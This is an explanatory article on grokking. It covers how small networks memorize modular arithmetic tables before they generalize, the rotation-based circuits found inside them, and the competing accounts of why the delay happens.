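# Grokking and the evidence from inside neural networks on memorizing and generalizing

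## What is grokking, and how was it discovered?

Grokking is when a neural network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. For much of its training, the network answers nearly all of its training examples correctly but does little better than guessing on other examples. Later, with no change to the data or training procedure, its accuracy on those other examples climbs to near 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described and named the effect in *Grokking*, using networks that fit on a single graphics processor.

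Grokking is also relevant to larger networks. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) begin *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* with the worry that a large language model that seems to understand the world may only be repeating pieces of its training text. A grokking network is convenient for studying the difference because it memorizes first and generalizes later in a single training run, and it is small enough for researchers to inspect every weight.

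### Some terms from machine learning

A neural network computes its output by combining an input with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. At each training step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes a measure of error called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Accuracy is the share of right answers. The loss is finer-grained because it depends on how much probability the network gave to the right answer, and it rises steeply as that probability nears zero. So the loss on a set of examples can get much worse while the accuracy stays the same.

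In the tasks where researchers first saw grokking, the network chooses from a fixed list of answers. It gives each answer a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

Researchers train a network on some of their examples, the training data, and hold back the rest as test data (or validation data; work on grokking rarely separates the two). Memorization means fitting the training examples in a way that does not give right answers on new ones. Generalization means giving right answers on new examples. A network that does well on the training data and badly on the test data has overfitted. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) compares overfitting to drawing a wiggly line that passes through every dot on a chart but misses new dots. Engineers typically stop training when overfitting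 sets in.

A common defence against overfitting is weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the weights. A weight stays large only if training on the data keeps counteracting the shrinkage.

The transformer is the type of network behind today's large language models. It turns each symbol of its input, called a token, into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the input, and a second step processes each position separately. The network computes the logits from the final lists.

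In research on how trained networks work, a circuit is a part of a network's computation that does an identifiable job. Researchers often test a claim to have found a circuit by ablation, which means removing that part of the computation and seeing what the network can no longer do.

### Modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so 8 + 5 = 1 modulo 12. Modulo 97, every answer is one of the 97 numbers from 0 to 96. For example, 60 + 50 = 13 modulo 97, because 110 is 13 more than 97.

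Division works too when the modulus is prime. The result of x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Modulo 7, for example, 3/5 = 2, because 5 × 2 = 10, which is 3 more than 7. The answers don't rise steadily, since 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5 come out as 3, 6 and 2. Someone who knows the rule can fill in the whole table of answers, but memorizing some entries gives little help with the others.

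### An experiment left running

Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. According to MIT Technology Review, the models memorized the sums but failed on new ones until the pair accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference that a colleague had gone on vacation and forgotten to stop the training. Either way, after the extra training the network was accurate on sums it had never seen. The team took the word "grok" from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used it to mean understanding a thing so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of it.

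### The design of the 2022 experiments

Power and colleagues built each task from the table of a binary operation, a rule that takes two elements and returns a third. The table for addition modulo 97, for example, has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. They trained the network on a random fraction of the cells and tested it on the rest. They compare filling in the missing cells to solving a Sudoku. Their dozen operations included modular addition, subtraction and division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations in the group S5. This group consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, and composing two of them means carrying out one reordering after the other.

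Every element was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the symbol for 12 showed that it comes after 11. The network could learn about the elements only from how they combine in the training equations.

For such a network, multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is therefore the same task as adding modulo p − 1. When p = 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so each nonzero number has an exponent, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo 6. Thus 2 × 6 = 5 modulo 7, and the exponents of 2, 6 and 5 are 2, 3 and 5. Renaming each number by its exponent turns the multiplication table into the addition table. Division and subtraction are related in the same way, and in the experiments the networks needed about the same amount of data to learn each.

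In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later tested directly whether the names matter. They took the table for addition modulo 97, shuffled the names of its rows, its columns and its answers, and trained a simpler network than a transformer on ten such tables. All 30 runs memorized and then generalized, with a median final accuracy of 100% on the held-out cells. They also ran 24 trials on random tables, constrained only so that each symbol appeared once in every row and column. These runs fitted their training cells but got under 0.14% of the held-out cells right, which is worse than the roughly 1% expected from guessing. The networks rely on regularity in the table to generalize, and the random tables have almost none.

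### What Power and colleagues found

The network was a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that encode the symbols. The best-known result is for division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. Validation loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it fell. A researcher who stopped at step 10,000, which would have seemed like ample training, would have recorded ordinary overfitting that was still getting worse.

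The climb in this run happened somewhere within a span of roughly 900,000 steps, so "late" is a safer description than "sudden", the word people often use for grokking.

With less training data, the networks took much longer to generalize, but over a range of dataset sizes their final accuracy stayed at 100%, where one would normally expect it to drop. On the S5 task, with around 25–30% of the table used for training, removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. If that 1% means one percentage point of the table, going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training data changed far less, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tending to fall as the data shrank.

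Power and colleagues also compared training methods on S5, giving each 100,000 steps. Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the other changes they tried. Pulling the weights towards their starting values also helped, but less. The team concluded that a preference for small weights explains part, but not all, of the benefit of weight decay. Random noise during training also helped, and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) had to fall within a roughly tenfold range.

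On some operations, the network did not generalize within the allotted steps. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorized its training data, even when trained on 95% of the table. Shehper and Vaswani (2026), in *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, trained the same kind of transformer on 12 operations with half of each table, for up to 50,000 passes through the data. Grokking occurred on eight of them. The failures don't prove that longer runs would fail too, since grokking can occur long after memorization, but they do seem to follow a pattern.

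Doshi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, propose one. On their hypothesis a network can generalize when the answer has the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)): apply one function to x and another to y, add the results, and apply a third function to the sum. Multiplication qualifies through the exponents described above. They tested pairs of operations that differ by a single term, using two-layer networks without attention and half of each table:

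| Operation | Test accuracy, modulo 97 | Test accuracy, modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4x + y²)³ + xy | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y | 72.32% | 2.64% |

Training accuracy was 100% in every case. The contrast is striking, but the hypothesis is unproven, and it is very unlikely to mark the exact boundary for transformers. In the 2022 paper, a network generalized on an operation that lacks the required form, which divides x by y when y is odd and subtracts y from x when y is even. The 72% in the last row shows that a network can finish training far above chance but well short of a general solution.

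An experiment in the appendix of the 2022 paper suggests that a network can memorize exceptions and still learn a general rule. Power and colleagues gave some of the training equations wrong answers, taken at random from other equations. Every run still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, including on the wrong answers, and up to 1,000 of these outliers made little difference to accuracy on unseen equations. The team had considered that a network might learn the rule and override the wrong answers, but they did not see this happen. Quanta Magazine reports that a team at the University of Maryland later did see it in their own network, which gave the correct answers even for the corrupted entries after grokking. Whether a network keeps the exceptions seems to depend on the network and how it is trained.

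Finally, the team projected the output-layer weights of networks that had generalized onto two dimensions, with one point for each possible answer. For modular addition, some of the plots showed the numbers arranged in a ring, and repeatedly adding 8 traced a path around it. The input did not specify that the numbers form a cycle. For S5, the permutations fell into clusters that correspond to known subdivisions of the group. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

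### Two limits in the paper itself

The long delay occurs only under certain conditions. Power and colleagues found that it typically occurred when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize at all within the allotted steps. With more data, the training and validation curves tracked each other more closely. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained on only 20% of the addition table because networks trained on larger fractions generalize without the delay. In one of their runs, the network reached 100% training accuracy by step 1,000 and passed 99% on the test data at step 33,000. Pearce and colleagues call grokking a contingent phenomenon, one that disappears when the size of the network, the amount of data or the weight decay is not just right.

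The second limit is that the famous million-step run used unusual settings. The team trained most of their networks with weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps. For this run they switched weight decay off and raised the budget tenfold, "for emphasizing how late" generalization can begin. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) used OpenAI's published code to train networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. Without weight decay, some runs had not generalized after 500,000 steps. With weight decay at OpenAI's setting or twice that strength, all of them generalized within 6,000 steps, and at the higher strength there was no pronounced period of overfitting. The million-step run therefore shows how long the delay can be, but it is weak evidence of how long the delay usually is. It also shows that a network can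 grok without weight decay, which later explanations of the delay have had to account for.

The 2022 paper tentatively suggested that networks generalize because noise in the training drives the weights towards simpler solutions. The rings came from finished networks, and they don't show how a network gets from the positions of two numbers to the position of their sum. The accuracy curves also don't show whether the general solution appeared all at once near the end or had been forming for tens of thousands of steps while validation accuracy stood still. Finding out required examining what changed inside a network during those steps.

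## What does a network learn when it groks modular addition?

The network learns to add by rotation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyzed a network that had grokked addition modulo 113. They found that it places each number on several circles, combines the two positions into a single rotation, and scores every possible answer by how close it lies to the result. These circles fit the rings that Power and colleagues had plotted. Once the team knew the method, they could look for it earlier in training, and they found that it had been developing for thousands of steps before test accuracy began to rise.

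The network is a single-layer transformer that takes two numbers followed by an equals sign as input. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, with weight decay set to 1. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, while test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

### Addition as rotation

Mark the numbers from 0 to P − 1 at equal distances around a circle. The number a then sits at the angle wa, where w = 2π/P, and its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). This is frequency 1. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k times as long, so w = 2πk/P, and the numbers land on the circle in a different order. The algorithm runs as follows:

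1. The embedding, which turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb at a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention step and the neurons after it combine these into the coordinates of the point at angle w(a + b), using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). A sum larger than P simply goes past a full turn, so the wrapping around needs no separate step.
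3. For every possible answer c, the output weights turn back by c. This gives cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is right and is smaller otherwise.
4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

Take P = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so that the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 has coordinates (−0.901, 0.434) and the number 5 has (−0.223, −0.975). The formulas in step 2 give (0.62, 0.78), which is the position of the number 1. Step 3 then gives these scores:

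| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1.00 and the best wrong answer scores 0.62. With both frequencies, the scores are 2.00 and 0.40, because the answers next to the right one on one circle are further from it on the other. Using more than one frequency matters much more when P = 113. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two scores add up to almost zero.

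### The evidence for the algorithm

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relies on five of the 56 distinct frequencies, which they call the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, over all pairs of inputs and all possible answers.

The team also used ablation to test whether the network depends on these frequencies, which a good fit alone doesn't show. Removing any one of the five from the logits made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. That improvement has no practical effect because the loss was already only 0.00000024, but it means the rest of the logits contributed nothing useful. In four more training runs, removing all the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, compared with about 4.7 for guessing evenly among 113 answers.

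The evidence is weaker for how the network carries out step 2, which requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this, but only two of the network's four attention heads (parallel units within the attention step) seemed to, each at one frequency. The other two heads mostly amplified the signal. The multiplication at the other three frequencies presumably happens in the neurons. The team showed that the neurons output the right products, with over 90% of the variance explained in each case, but did not show in detail how neurons that only add up their inputs and cut off negative values can produce them.

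### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two progress measures, quantities that change gradually during training and track the mechanism behind a sudden change in performance. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies and a constant remain in the logits, and it tracks how well the general circuit would do on its own. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when only the key frequencies are removed, so it tracks how much the network can still do from memory.

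| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | stays high | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

Training loss is also flat throughout circuit formation, so neither of the usual curves shows that the network is moving from one way of fitting its training data to another.

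Test accuracy jumps only in cleanup because the logits are the sum of what the general circuit and the memorizing weights produce. Both favour the right answer on training pairs, but on unseen pairs the memorizing weights add noise, which can outweigh the circuit's contribution while the noise is large. Restricted loss leaves that noise out, so it starts to fall first. Once the circuit fits the training data by itself, the memorizing weights no longer lower the loss enough to offset weight decay, and they shrink. The name "cleanup" is slightly misleading, since restricted loss is still falling, which means the circuit is still improving. Accuracy also makes the change look more sudden than it is. An answer counts as right only when the correct logit is the largest of the 113, so a modest shift in the balance between the circuit and the noise can correct many answers at about the same time.

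### What the measures can and cannot date

Restricted loss can only be computed after training, because the key frequencies are identified from the finished network. These frequencies also vary between runs, and the other four runs used three or four each. The team avoided needing to know the key frequencies by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which produced broadly similar curves. But this still requires knowing that the solution consists of frequencies, which nobody would know in advance for an unfamiliar task.

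Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come. All five runs had finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, yet circuit formation and cleanup took different lengths of time in each. Researchers have made more progress in explaining which frequencies a network ends up with. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) derived the early training of a simple two-layer network from the statistics of its training data. In their approximation, which assumes small starting weights, each frequency in a neuron grows separately, at a speed that depends on those weights. Weight decay acts as a threshold that only fast-growing frequencies pass. This would explain why runs that differ only in their random starting weights end up with different frequencies, though it doesn't predict when grokking happens.

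By other measures, the internal change happens at other times. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked the effective rank of the embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In simple networks without attention, the effective rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its value after long further training. For addition, the embedding took a median of 18,000 more steps to settle, about as long as it had taken to grok. In transformers trained to convergence, the effective rank at grokking was only 1.3 to 1.5 times its final value. One cause of the difference was layer normalization, a common component that rescales the numbers passing through a network. A transformer without it had completed 87% of the fall in effective rank by the time it grokked, compared with 25% for a transformer with it, although this comparison used few runs.

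None of this overturns the three phases. Nanda and colleagues studied a network without layer normalization and tracked their measures through the whole run. Truong describes the audit as complementary to their work, and also cites Sivasankar's measure of Fourier structure, which reaches its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. Grokking is marked by accuracy crossing a threshold, and some parts of the internal change come before that point and others after it.

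### Do all networks learn the same algorithm?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that rotation is a special case of a more general method. A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and each frequency is one representation. Under this hypothesis, a network trained on any group stores matrices for its inputs, multiplies them, and scores each answer with a simple sum over the result.

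Chughtai and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on seven groups, including the permutation group S5. But over 50 runs on S5, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The researchers conclude that their results support a weak form of universality, in which all networks draw on one family of circuits, and count against a strong form, in which they all learn the same circuits.

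Their main S5 network also generalized in stages. By about epoch 250 it had learned the representation that records whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible answers. It didn't learn the representation that can single out the right answer until about epoch 50,000. The three phases also appeared on this task, though they partly overlapped.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks can do modular addition in more than one way. They call the algorithm above the Clock. When they fixed the attention so that it could not respond to the input, and so could not multiply, the network used a different method, which they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the sum.

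The drawback of a Pizza is that its signal is weak when the midpoint is near the centre. Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all make 1. At frequency 1, a Clock would give the right answer a score of 1.00 for each pair. A Pizza multiplies that score by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, giving 1.00, 0.62 and 0.22. Additional circles compensate, because two numbers on nearly opposite sides of one circle are closer together on another. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when cut down to one circle, and 91.4% with three.

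As Zhong and colleagues increased the influence of attention, networks shifted from Pizza to Clock, and some in between may have combined the two. Many networks used neither, since only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers they trained had circular embeddings. Their test for a circle was strict and many of these transformers had weakened attention, so the figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary transformers learn non-circular embeddings. But networks with other embeddings, such as points along a line, also reached 100% accuracy on unseen sums. Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these networks for later.

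In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that much of this variety is superficial. They compare the networks' method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of numbers that lie close together at its frequency and include the answer. Sets from different frequencies overlap only at the right answer. The researchers show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained match this.

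They acknowledge that this is a more abstract kind of sameness, and compare Clock and Pizza to two programs that implement one search method with different data structures. They also report that a later study by Stander and colleagues found a different kind of circuit in networks trained on permutations, which in their view refutes the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal. They have not tested their own account on the many groups that lie between modular addition and permutations.

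Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the input to the neurons at a single frequency. In both networks, the input formed the filled disc that comes from adding two points on a circle, whereas a Clock should have produced only the rim.

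If so, step 2 needs revising. Much of the conflict with Nanda and colleagues may come from measuring at different points, since the 2023 evidence for products comes mostly from the neurons' output and the disc is in their input. A network could add the two points first and produce the products when the neurons cut off negative values. Attention would then do less of the multiplying than in the 2023 account. The evidence is stronger for the periodic inputs in step 1 and the combining of several frequencies in steps 3 and 4.

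### From memory to understanding?

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, call the change in this network "a transition from rote memorization to principled understanding". For them, understanding means seeing how things connect, and a model has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorized facts and has a compact circuit that links them. They argue that the modular-addition circuit meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding because it rests on facts of geometry, brings thousands of sums under one rule, replaces stored cases with something smaller, and gives right answers in new cases.

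They caution that the understanding is "crystallized", meaning fixed once training ends, and doesn't show whether a model can work out a new principle on the spot. They also note that large language models run such circuits alongside much cruder mechanisms. The dispute over step 2 adds a smaller qualification. A Pizza network gets from the midpoint to the answer using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, so the geometry it relies on is only roughly true.

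The gradual measures make it hard to say when the transition happened. From epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400, the network contained a fading memorized solution and a growing general one, and both affected every answer. The rule was taking shape well before epoch 9,400, the network got most new cases right around epoch 10,000, and the memorized solution was not gone until after that. A definition that requires all three conditions gives a late date, but no single event in the network corresponds to that date.

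The 2022 experiment with wrong training answers had already suggested that a network can learn the rule and still keep exceptions to it. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 10% of the answers replaced by random ones and found that this can depend on weight decay. With no weight decay, the network memorized all the training answers and got none of the unseen sums right. With weight decay at 0.0005, it generalized but lost the random answers. At 0.0001, it generalized and kept the random answers, scoring almost 100% on the correct training sums, the random ones and the unseen ones. It is unclear whether this last network understands addition by Beckmann and Queloz's definition, though it answers new sums about as well as a network that has dropped its exceptions.

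Even the finished circuit depends on stored information. Because the symbols are arbitrary, the network has to store a position for each of the 113 numbers at each frequency. Chughtai and colleagues describe the embeddings in their networks as memorized lookup tables. Unlike a memorized answer, which helps with only one sum, the stored position of 12 helps with every sum that includes 12.

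## Why does generalization come late, and does this happen beyond small tasks?

In most explanations of grokking, generalization comes late when a network can memorize its training data faster than it can build a general solution. The explanations differ on why the general solution takes over when the network already gets the training answers right, and on what determines how long this takes.

### The cost of memorizing

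Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that weight decay makes the general solution win. A network with perfect training accuracy can still lower its loss by making the right logits larger, which moves its probabilities closer to 1. Larger logits generally need larger weights, and weight decay penalizes those. In effect, training minimizes

prediction loss + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

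where α is the strength of the weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it gets large logits out of a small weight norm. When a network contains a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing one, strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one lowers this total, even though training accuracy cannot rise any further.

A delay also requires the generalizing circuit to be slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two fixed lookup tables and let training adjust only how strongly each one counted. The simulation grokked when the generalizing table was both more efficient and slower to learn. The test loss never fell when that table was less efficient, and it fell together with the training loss when both tables were equally fast to learn.

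The difference in efficiency depends on the amount of data. Suppose a trained network gets one more training example. A generalizing circuit already gives the right answer, so it needs no extra weight to reach a given logit. A memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong, so the network has to use extra weight to store it.

A generalizing circuit needs a constant weight norm, N_gen, while the norm a memorizing circuit needs, N_mem(D), grows with the number of examples D. Memorizing three or four examples presumably takes a smaller norm than generalizing. As D grows, the two norms become equal at the critical dataset size, where N_mem(D) = N_gen. Weight decay favours memorizing below this size and generalizing above it. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits alike, so it should not change the critical size, though it may change how long grokking takes.

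Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm that memorizing and generalizing networks need to produce a given logit, using one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They trained the memorizing networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. They trained the generalizing networks on large training sets and checked that the rotation circuit produced over 95% of the logits' size. The norm needed rose with the number of training examples in the memorizing networks and stayed flat in the generalizing ones. It also varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing networks needed less norm than some generalizing ones, so the critical training set size differs from run to run.

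### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If this account is right, grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues took networks that had generalized perfectly and kept training them on only part of the same data. When the remaining set was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. As they varied the size of the set, accuracy dropped sharply at almost exactly the same size whatever the strength of weight decay. Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new material, but these networks trained only on examples they had already seen.

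They also looked for networks that generalize only partially. Near the critical training-set size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might keep both and reach only middling test accuracy, an outcome they call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, about 12–16% of the table. At least six clearly semi-grokked, and the run they show in detail settled at 83% test accuracy.

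Ungrokking is stronger evidence than semi-grokking. The account did not strictly require semi-grokking, since it also allows one circuit to dominate completely near the critical size. The researchers also suspect that many semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training, because other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before doing so. Even so, a network can rely on a mixture of memorized answers and a general rule for a very long time.

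### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in the million-step run of 2022. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is therefore incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting weights, has its own weaker tendency to produce efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to it.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say their experiments refute the link to weight decay. They trained one network until it grokked addition modulo 113, then trained a second network on addition modulo 107, partly to match the first network's output probabilities. The second network generalized without weight decay, even when trained on only 20% of the addition table, and its weight norm kept rising.

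This result is harder to interpret because the teacher's probabilities may carry information about the general solution that the answers alone lack. Without the teacher, the network trained on 30% of the table grokked with weight decay, but did not grok within 15,000 iterations without it. Singh and colleagues put the critical dataset size at about 25% of the table, but that figure seems to reflect how long they trained. Some of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained on at most 16% of the table generalized fully after much longer training.

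*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner counterexample. They trained a small two-layer network on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent, no weight decay and no teacher, and it grokked while its weight norm rose. With the usual loss, a rising norm could still fit the efficiency account, because the logits also keep growing and the network might produce larger logits per unit of norm. But they trained the network towards fixed target values, which leaves little room for that explanation.

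Weight decay may help partly by preventing rounding errors. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) cites work by Prieto and colleagues that attributes the absence of grokking without regularization (weight decay and similar constraints) to these errors. Once the correct answer's logit is far enough above the others, the computer rounds that answer's probability to exactly 1, the loss becomes zero and learning stops. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the logits small. It probably does more than that, because Singh and colleagues used a loss function designed to avoid the rounding problem, and their network still failed to grok in 15,000 iterations without weight decay or a teacher.

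Weight decay may also matter after grokking. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network without weight decay on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network grokked, and its test accuracy peaked at about a million steps. By ten million steps, test accuracy had dropped to around 50%, while training accuracy was still perfect. With a little weight decay, test accuracy slipped slightly and then held near its peak.

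They found a similar decline in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113. Its average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%, which is still well above chance, although their abstract describes a collapse "back to chance". They do not state the weight decay for this run. The three frequencies that dominated the transformer's embedding at its peak were still the strongest after the decline, but their share of the embedding's total energy had dropped from about 89% to 12%. The transformer seems to have kept the rule alongside a great deal of other activity, rather than simply returning to its state before grokking.

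Together these results show that a network can grok without its weight norm falling. They don't rule out a competition between a fast solution and a slow one, or contradict the evidence that weight decay favours the general solution. What favours that solution without weight decay is still unknown, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

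### Lazy and rich training

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay by how the weights move. A network with many weights can often fit its training data while each weight hardly changes. During this lazy phase, its output is approximately

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

where x is the input, w₀ the starting weights and w the current ones. The term ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output responds to a small change in each weight. Because this list stays as it was at the start, the network behaves like a linear model. It can combine its random starting representations of the input in new proportions, but it cannot improve them. In the later, rich phase the representations themselves change to suit the task. Grokking occurs when the starting representations are good enough to fit the training data but too poor to generalize from.

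Their main example is a network that learns the square of a weighted sum of D inputs. The number of examples it needs grows with D² if the network is lazy, but only with D if it changes its representations. When D = 100, that is 10,000 examples versus 100, ignoring constant factors. Grokking is possible between these two amounts. With fewer examples the network never generalizes, and with more it generalizes right away.

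Researchers can also use this account to control the delay. Multiplying a network's output by a large factor keeps the network lazy for longer, since tiny changes to the weights can then fit the data. Kumar and colleagues lengthened or removed the delay by changing this factor alone, including in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. They did the same on MNIST, where Liu and colleagues had induced grokking in 2022 by enlarging the starting weights. Large starting weights also make a network lazy, which would explain why weight norm had seemed so important.

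*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) therefore treats grokking as a result of poor initialization, which engineers can avoid by starting the network in the rich phase. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) brings the two accounts closer together by showing that the network moves quickly to the lazy solution and then drifts slowly towards the rich one, and that weight decay can trigger or speed up the drift. I don't think either account replaces the other. The lazy-to-rich account better explains how long the delay lasts and why it can vanish, but it does not obviously explain why a network would ungrok when some of its training examples are removed.

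### A linear model can grok

Xu and colleagues proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model's output is a weighted sum of fixed quantities computed from the input, so it has no internal representations to improve or layers in which to build a circuit.

The proof depends on having more weights than training examples. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the examples constrain the weights in at most 100 independent directions. Gradient descent corrects the errors in those directions quickly, and the training error vanishes. The weights keep their random starting values in the other 900 directions. These values have no effect on the training examples but make predictions on new inputs worse, and only weight decay removes them.

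At each step, weight decay multiplies what is left by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. With the researchers' default values, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, what is left halves about every 6,900 steps. If λ is ten times smaller, halving takes about 69,000 steps. The delay grows in proportion to 1/λ, so a small enough λ can make it arbitrarily long.

In the simplest case they analyze, the right answer is always zero. The model fits its training examples, does badly on new inputs for a long time, and eventually learns to output zero everywhere. It has no algorithm to discover, and its error on new inputs shrinks at a steady proportional rate rather than dropping suddenly. The delay is the time this error takes to fall below a chosen threshold. The experiments with nonzero targets are not much more demanding, because at the default settings a model that always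 answered zero would have an average squared error of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01 for successful generalization.

A delayed jump in test performance is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a network has learned a reasoning circuit. For modular addition, the evidence came from examining the network's internals. The proof doesn't show that transformers grok for the same reason as linear models, and Xu and colleagues leave open whether anyone can prove that a lazy-to-rich transition produces grokking.

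### Memorizing first is not a necessary stage

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat the delay as a race between memorizing and generalizing whose outcome depends on the size of the model. They trained small transformers of many widths on half of each division table modulo primes from 97 to 139. For each size, they measured how many epochs the model took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions and how many it took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information.

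Very small models learned neither the training data nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized with no delay, and even larger ones memorized first and generalized later. Song and Ye estimate that their transformers can store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize the training answers modulo 113. Some models generalized immediately even though they were above the estimated size needed to memorize their table, because finding the rule was quicker.

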